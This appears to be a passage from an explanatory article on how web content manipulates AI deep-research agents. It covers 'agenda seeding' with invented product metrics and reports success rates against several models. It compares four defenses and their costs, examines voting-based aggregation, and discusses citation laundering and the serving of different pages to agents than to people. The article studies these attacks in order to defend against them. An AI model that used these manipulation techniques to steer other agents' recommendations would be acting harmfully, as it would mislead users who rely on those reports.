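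The models differed in how much weight they gave the index. On thinly covered topics, the attacker's product became the top pick in 47.5% of runs with Qwen, 30% with Kimi and 7.5% with DeepSeek. DeepSeek mentioned the index in all its reports but rarely based its ranking on it.

These results show that the attack can work, but they don't estimate how often it would succeed against a commercial product. One model wrote the whole miniature web, and a simple keyword search ranked its pages. At least 99% of the runs reached the attacker's pages, whereas three new sites on the real web would have to compete with established ones. The agents couldn't draw on prior knowledge, because every product was invented. The team also switched off the models' reasoning mode, which may have made them easier to fool, as it did in HAE-GEO. The 100 runs behind each figure cover only 20 categories, so they are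 less informative than 100 separate questions would be.

### Four defenses and their costs

The team tried four defenses, including a detector that discarded pages containing instructions to an AI. Root-query anchoring dropped follow-up searches that were too far from the original question. A verification prompt told the agent to cross-check its sources and rely only on claims that several independent sources supported.

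The fourth, *provenance tagging*, is the team's own idea. When the agent searches for a named concept that only one site has mentioned, the software marks the resulting pages as depending on that single source. The agent must not let those pages alone decide its conclusion, because pages found by searching for the "Transient Load Stability Index" will naturally mention it, and this doesn't confirm that it matters.

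The next table combines Qwen and DeepSeek over both levels of coverage, which is why the rate without a defense is 20%.

| Defense | Attacker's product picked | Correct pick under attack | Correct pick without attack | Tokens per run without attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% | 10,400 |
| Injection detector | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% | 17,600 |
| Root-query anchoring | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% | 10,300 |
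| Verification prompt | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% | 10,700 |
| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% | 10,500 |

The detector flagged none of the agenda-seeding pages, because they contained no commands, and it used about 69% more tokens. Root-query anchoring reduced searches for the invented measure but didn't change the result. A question about a power station's load stability is close to one about the best power station, and the agent often found the attacker's pages in its first, general searches anyway.

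The verification prompt was the only defense that cut the attacker's success substantially, and it did so mostly by making the agent name a top pick less often. With the prompt, the agent named no top pick in 12.5% of runs without an attack and in 22.5% of runs with one. If attackers targeted one question in every hundred, then over a thousand questions the prompt would prevent about one recommendation of an attacker's product and lose about 137 correct recommendations. Many users would accept "no clear winner" as an answer in some of those cases, even though every question in this test had a clear winner.

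Provenance tagging helped a little and had almost no downside. It took effect in only 21% of attacked runs, because the agent often saw the measure on two sites before searching for it. When the attacker put a second guide on another site, tagging reduced the attack's success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%, a difference of two runs.

A user could also name her criteria before the research begins and tell the agent to rank products only by those. If the agent followed her instruction, an invented index could appear in the report without affecting the ranking. But a laptop buyer who had never heard of hinge failures would leave hinges off her list, and the agent could not add them. Nobody appears to have tested this trade-off.

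### Counting answers from separate sources

In *robust aggregation*, the agent gets an answer from each source separately, then combines the answers by a rule that limits each source's influence. The simplest rule is a vote. If honest pages give one laptop a lead of four votes, three malicious pages can't overturn it, whatever they contain.

Xiang and colleagues extended this idea to written answers by counting keywords, with the results described earlier. Each source can add only one to a keyword's count, however often it repeats the word, and sources with no relevant information aren't counted. The developer must also choose how many pages to read together. Larger groups give the model more context for each answer, but they produce fewer votes, and one malicious page can corrupt its whole group.

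The guarantee depends on useful honest pages outnumbering malicious ones. Xiang and colleagues point out that otherwise even a person working only from those pages couldn't reliably find the right answer. They consider this assumption reasonable for web search because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. That is plausible for a question about the height of Everest, but less so for one about a new laptop with six reviews.

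With agenda seeding, the assumption can fail even on a well-covered topic. Suppose the agent asks which power station scores best on the invented index. None of the 18 honest pages has an answer, so the vote counts only the attacker's two pages and is unanimous. The result depends on how many honest sources address the particular question, and an attacker who invents the question can ensure that none do.

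Counting sites also doesn't establish that they are independent. Forty reviews may all repeat one press release, and a single company can own a dozen review sites. An honest majority can be wrong too. If most reviewers tested the laptop before the manufacturer changed its hinge supplier, a vote would outweigh the one owner who noticed the difference.

### Why a correct citation can support a false claim

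Users often rely on citations to judge whether to trust a report. Software can catch citation errors by comparing each sentence in the report with the page it cites. *Security of Deep Research Agents* cites a 2023 measurement in which sources fully supported only about half the sentences written by AI search engines.

But the check only compares the report with its source, so a false claim passes if it matches the source. If the report says that the X14's hinge survived 50,000 cycles and cites the maker's page, the citation is accurate even if the claim is false. The survey calls this "citation laundering", because a planted claim gains credibility from the accurate citations around it. In the WARP tests, Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it retrieved the page.

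Checking whether each source is true would not catch everything either. The survey describes a study in which entirely true but distracting pages reduced search agents' accuracy by an average of 5.9 percentage points.

A suspicious reader who opens the link may not see what the agent read, because a website can recognize an agent and send it a different page from the one people see. None of the 34 studies in the survey specifically tests this trick against research agents. The survey suggests fetching cited pages again from an independent location and comparing the copies.

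Testing the hinge claim itself means tracing it to its origin. The survey proposes checking when a claim first appeared and whether the sites that repeat it are connected. For the X14, the agent would look for the laboratory's own record of the test. If it found only pages that cite the manufacturer, it should report the 50,000-cycle figure as the manufacturer's claim.
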